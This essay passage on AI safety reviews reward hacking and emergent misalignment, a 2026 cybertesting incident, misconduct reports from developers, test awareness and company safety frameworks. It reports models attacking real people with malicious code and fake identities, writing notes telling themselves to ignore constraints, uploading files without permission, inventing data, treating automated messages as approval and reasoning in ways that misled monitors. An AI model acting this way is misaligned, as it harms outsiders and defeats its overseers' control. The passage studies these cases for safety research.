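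Other researchers found a broader effect. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists two 2025 studies, by Taylor and colleagues and by MacDiarmid and colleagues, among those that reproduced emergent misalignment from examples such as reward hacks. The disagreement may come from differences in the models, kinds of cheating or tests. A developer can't rule out the spread of cheating by running one standard set of questions, because the model Wang and colleagues tested would have passed.

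Reward hacking also connects unforeseen abilities to unforeseen behaviour more directly than insecure code does. A more capable model can find flaws in the scoring that a weaker one would miss. If it finds one during training, it gets a reward for cheating, and what it learns may affect its conduct elsewhere. A new ability could therefore change a model's disposition, rather than only make an existing one more dangerous. The experiments support the link between rewarded cheating and conduct elsewhere, but they don't show how often a new ability starts this process in ordinary training.

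### Good behaviour can spread too

Good behaviour learned in training can spread to other tasks, just as bad behaviour can. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to reduce misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, worked almost as well, reducing them to 0.5%.

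Anthropic found a less artificial example while investigating why its models sometimes misread evidence in ways that justified carrying on with a task. Adding more exercises in good conduct to reinforcement learning reduced this bias on a test the company had kept out of training. So the tendency to generalise from narrow lessons doesn't inevitably make models worse, and developers can use it to improve them.

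Further training may reduce a model's misbehaviour in ordinary conversations without removing it everywhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that researchers trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The model almost never misbehaved on the standard questions. But it gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the researchers added instructions that resembled the original programming tasks.

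The model may simply have learned to behave differently in different settings, without deliberately hiding anything. But a developer who tested only the ordinary setting would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone.

### The test of July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a computer-security challenge 122 times on seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

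Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took them in one of 35 runs. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because UK AISI had given the models internet access and turned off the companies' safety filters to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution. But Mythos 5 sometimes acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge legitimately.

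The main surprise was the models' conduct, rather than their skill at hacking, which UK AISI was running the test to measure. The institute had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. It wrote that the behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". Ability still mattered, because UK AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

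Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise, so it may have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in simulation. They added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the challenge, then either let the model continue or asked it whether an attack would do harm. The more evidence they added, the more often it answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person. Yet even with 16 additions to its notes, it continued the attack in every run. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

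Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the harm but often did not act on it. Järviniemi and colleagues think it used a kind of "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, but they found no clearly bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. They suspect that training favoured completing the task, but they don't have the information about its training needed to confirm this.

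Anthropic had meanwhile found four incidents in its own security tests in which models reached real systems after being told they had no internet access. It first described three of them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it, and was much less likely to go ahead when given clues that it wasn't allowed to. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued.

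Anthropic concluded that these incidents did not involve a new kind of misalignment. It had already reported milder cases of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models. But the incidents changed its view of how serious the consequences could be. Its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misconduct this severe, partly because they had never included a security challenge that gave mixed signs of being real and had no legitimate solution. The company had foreseen the type of behaviour but badly underestimated its strength, much as a forecaster might foresee an ability but misjudge how good a model will be at it.

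### OpenAI's six reports

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a system for disclosing misconduct by its models, along with six reports from the previous six months. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behaviour* (2026) describes some of the behaviour, which OpenAI called "unexpected or concerning". An unreleased research model added instructions to ignore its normal constraints to its own notes. Another model had worked out an answer with code but needed an online source to cite, so it put a file on the public internet without asking the user. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol instructed itself to invent missing data.

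None of these actions required a surprising ability. Models had been able to write notes, upload files and make up data for some time. If anything was surprising, it was what they did with those abilities and when. A more capable model that works for longer without supervision has more chances to do such things, and its notes to itself can influence many later steps.

Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs an AI security company, told the Associated Press that the deceit made perfect sense. If a model has taken a shortcut and its objective is a good grade, hiding the shortcut helps it get one. This explanation makes the general pattern predictable, at least in hindsight, but OpenAI could not have used it to predict which model would publish a file or how often. Those details matter a great deal to a developer deciding what to let a model do without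 permission.

### Measuring misconduct and reducing it

Once researchers know what kind of misconduct to look for, they can measure it. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why the models stopped in the other runs:

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for stopping |
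|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

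Models' reasons for attacking or holding back matter as much as how often they attack. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so its score was poor evidence of what a more capable model with similar tendencies would do. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that practical obstacles might partly explain why attempts became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Reading the weaker models' reasoning would have given a developer some warning.

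However, more capable models do not always misbehave more. The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 made far fewer attempts. Anthropic found a similar but smaller improvement when it recreated one of its incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work for signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. The number of incidents can't be turned into a rate, because most of those runs probably gave the models no opportunity to do comparable harm.

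These results are good evidence that some of a model's conduct can be predicted or controlled. But the figures depend heavily on the situation. Mythos 5.1's rate was 0.3% in one set of simulations and about 30% in another. A developer who relied on only the lower figure would have underestimated the other by a factor of about 100, even though both tests involved the same model and similar temptations.

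Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found that clearer instructions not to use the internet made GPT-6 Astra take unauthorised actions less often, but did not stop them entirely. It often asked for permission, then treated an automated message as approval.

### When a model suspects a test

The ability to recognise a test is the most difficult to allow for. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of the simulated challenges that it might be in a test of its alignment, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. They may have made fewer attempts because they were better behaved, better at noticing tests, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement was real.

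A simple calculation shows how large the uncertainty can be. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate m. If it recognises a share r of the tests, then:

measured rate = m × (1 − r)

If a model misbehaves 60% of the time except when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 3%. That is the same rate as for a model that misbehaves 3% of the time and recognises no tests. In real work, the first model would misbehave 20 times as often as the second, provided it never mistook that work for a test.

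Researchers could look only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but there may be few of them. If 5 runs out of 100 remain and the model behaves well in all 5, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 45%, since a model with that rate would behave well in all five about one time in twenty. Models also don't write down everything that affects their answers, so the model may be suspicious in a run without showing it.

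Suspicion can also distort results in the other direction, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in the real world. In 89% of the simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate of attempts may be higher than it would be outside a simulation. In Anthropic's recreation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. But Mythos 5 had also stated this while attacking real people, so researchers can't discount misconduct just because a model calls its surroundings fake.

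Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that its actions might do harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. This shows that the answers researchers get can depend on who the model has been told will read them. It doesn't show that the model was following a plan to deceive, and in the four incidents Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

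Misleading reasoning can defeat human precautions too. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught its earlier incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

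Researchers can check a model by looking at activity inside the network, without relying on its conduct in a test. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad. The model still scored 0% for misconduct at that level, and misconduct appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. When the researchers compared activity on the training data alone, without using their misconduct questions, the toxic persona and three sarcastic features were still among the 100 that had increased most. But they needed known examples of misconduct to establish which of those features mattered, and they don't know how well the method would work for misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

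## How much precaution does the uncertainty warrant?

Companies have to decide whether to train and release a model before anyone knows everything it can do or how it will behave. Governments have the same problem when they write rules for those companies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for firm evidence.

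That report, guided by more than 100 experts, doesn't settle how often abilities will appear without warning. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers "disagree on how unpredictable these capability leaps truly are" and can't yet tell whether new forecasting methods will help. They considered evidence published before December 2025, and some newer evidence supports each side. Researchers have used hints to forecast abilities that small models seemed to lack, but AI has also solved famous mathematical problems much sooner than experts expected.

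### When uncertainty is a reason to act

A precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose a company is considering a test for a dangerous ability that its new model probably doesn't have. On average, the test is worth its cost if:

p × d × f × H > c

Here p is the chance that the model has the ability, d is the chance that the test would reveal it, f is the share of the harm the company would then prevent, H is the harm if nobody acts, and c is the cost of testing. If p is 1%, d is 70%, f is 80% and H is $1 billion, testing prevents $5.6 million of harm on average, so a test that costs $2 million is worth running.

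False alarms raise the total cost to about $3 million if the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and each mistake causes a $20 million delay. Testing is still worthwhile as long as p is above roughly 0.5%. An expert who puts p at 1% and another who puts it at 10% can therefore agree to run the test without settling their disagreement.

Being unsure about p can even strengthen the case. Suppose the company thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The expected harm depends on the average of the two, which is about 5%. That is about five times higher than 1%, which looks like a sensible compromise because it is ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher one.

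This reasoning doesn't justify every precaution. Cancelling the model might cost the company and its users $500 million in lost benefits. For a harm of $1 billion, cancelling would save only $10 million on average if p is 1%, and $50 million if p is 5%. Cancelling would be worthwhile if the harm could reach $1 trillion, because a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $10 billion. People who disagree about halting AI development may be disagreeing about the worst possible outcome as much as about how predictable AI is. The effects of a precaution can be uncertain too. If a careful company cancels a model, its customers may switch to a less careful rival.

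A test is also a waste of money if no result would change what the company does, since f is then zero. A test is worth much more before a release that can't be undone than after it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it later, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public.

### How far apart tests can be

How often a developer needs to test depends on how suddenly abilities appear. Suppose an ability goes from rare to reliable while training computation grows by a factor of w, and the developer tests at every s-fold increase. The average number of tests that fall within the rise is log w / log s:

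| Growth in computation during the rise | Testing at every fourfold increase | Testing at every twofold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tenfold | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Hundredfold | 3.3 | 6.6 |

If an ability rises over a hundredfold increase in scale, a developer who tests at every fourfold increase will test at least three times during the rise, which is enough to see a trend. If it rises over only a twofold increase, the whole rise has an even chance of falling between two tests. The first test would then find almost no ability, and the second would find a reliable one. GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit sums rose almost this fast, at least with exact scoring.

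A developer can allow for the gap between tests by adding a safety margin, which means acting while the model still seems some way short of being dangerous. If the developer tests at every fourfold increase in scale, a sixfold margin more than covers the gap. But the margin works only if the test can distinguish a model that would become dangerous after a sixfold increase from one that would need a thousandfold increase. If the ability appears within a twofold increase, both models will score zero. The developer then needs a more sensitive test, such as one that gives partial credit or hints, to detect the rise earlier.

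Anthropic once used both a fourfold testing interval and a sixfold margin. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 to run comprehensive tests at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computation, and also after six months of improvements made following the initial training. It lengthened the latter interval from three months because it found that its teams were testing often at the expense of testing well. In the same revision, it dropped the fixed sixfold margin, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. That explanation was honest but hardly reassuring, because the need for a margin is greatest when nobody can calculate its proper size.

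Training computation is also an incomplete guide to when to test a model, because a finished model can still improve with better prompts or more computation for each answer. Bengio and colleagues note that this weakens rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation.

### What companies have promised

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most of them rely on "if-then commitments", in which the company commits to specified precautions if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. Agreeing on the response in advance makes it harder to ignore an unwelcome test result.

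The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- being trusted with enough access, and having enough skill, to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely
- automating research in fields such as AI itself

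A model would cross the last threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also count it as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the speed.

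Anthropic no longer sets a fixed amount of computation between tests. It promises a public risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. These extra analyses matter because capabilities can change a lot between reports. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI can complete grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

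Bengio and colleagues also summarise the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in place at the end of 2025. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. An ability rated "high" could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and requires safeguards. One rated "critical" could open up new routes, and OpenAI would halt development until its safeguards met a stricter standard. Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation and misaligned models. Its "early warning" tests have their own alert thresholds, which serve as a safety margin.

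Companies have sometimes added safeguards without proof that a model had crossed a capability threshold. In 2025, several did so because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The main weakness of these thresholds is that they cover only dangers somebody has thought of. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) addresses this more directly. For the most powerful models, companies that sign it agree to include open-ended testing for unexpected abilities and behaviour. They also agree to run lighter tests at chosen points during development, allow a safety margin, keep monitoring their models after release and report serious incidents. The code is voluntary, but following it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.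 The code leaves the size of the safety margin to each company, so it doesn't solve the problem that led Anthropic to drop its own margin.

Monitoring after release can catch abilities that testers missed, particularly if a company releases the model to a small group of users first. It comes too late for harm that occurs during testing, as in the UK AISI incident of July 2026. Bengio and colleagues also caution that there is little evidence on how well any of these practices work, partly because companies report few incidents.

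### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Since February 2026, it has separated the precautions it will take alone from stronger ones that it recommends for the whole industry but says it can't commit to unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

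In one important exception, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. The delay would last as long as necessary to make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. But the exception may seldom apply. Dario Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

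*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It asks for the option to slow down rather than an immediate halt. That is easier to justify under uncertainty, because developing the option means giving up much less than using it would, and people can decide later whether it is needed.

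### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a small step of this kind. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may later lengthen it.

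Amodei had recommended a much longer wait for the whole industry, with a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days that a government agency could extend. The Straits Times saw the difference as a sign of the pressure on companies to keep up with their rivals.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

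The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that keeping the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The pause in training alone would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

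Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not independent of Lifland's, and any mistake in the model would affect both.

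The wait also gives testers two weeks to look for unnoticed abilities or bad tendencies in a new model before it starts helping to build its successor. However, Anthropic has promised to wait a set number of days, not until the model has passed a particular test. Two weeks may be enough to run tests that already exist, but not to invent tests for a danger nobody expected.

### Is ordinary regulation enough?

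Some researchers think precautions aimed at sudden leaps are largely misplaced. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, even if the underlying methods improve quickly. People have to turn a new ability into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work, which is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Governments would therefore have time to adapt ordinary regulation.

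Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on resilience, society's ability to prevent and recover from harm whatever its source, for example by fixing flaws in widely used software. They consider estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe too unreliable to justify drastic restrictions, which could also concentrate power in a few companies. But they favour policies that produce better evidence, so they would have little reason to oppose a cheap test like the one in the worked example.

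There is good evidence that adoption can be slow. Bengio and colleagues, whose writing group included Kapoor, report that medical AI systems that match doctors in studies often need another three to five years for approval, training and integration into hospitals. The argument from slow adoption doesn't require abilities to improve gradually, since a hospital can take years to adopt an ability that appeared suddenly.

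The argument that slow adoption gives society time to respond is less convincing for harms that don't depend on wide adoption. Criminals can use a model's hacking skills as soon as they have access to it, and an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research almost immediately. Bengio and colleagues also note that major laws usually take years to pass, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

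An ordinary safeguard worked in the July 2026 incident, when the software project's maintainer refused Mythos 5's malicious code. A supporter of Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point to this, but one maintainer's refusal doesn't show that most others would have done the same.

### Do the precautions go far enough?

Other critics think the companies' precautions are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop the car. He calculates that if six more generations of models bring AI beyond human control, waiting 14 days for each would gain only 84 days. He believes anyone on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, even if competitors don't.

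The AI Futures Project also wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, but mainly to give governments time to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States couldn't do it alone. If China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. He still welcomes waiting periods, including the 14-day experiment, as practice for stronger measures.

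*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that companies must slow down to give safety work time to keep up. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei argues that a pause could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would sacrifice great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposes laws requiring companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

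The disagreement is mostly about how much time safety research needs and whether other countries would also stop. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would not settle either question. Even if researchers knew exactly when AI could automate its own development, Amodei and Lifland could still disagree about whether anyone would know how to control it by then.
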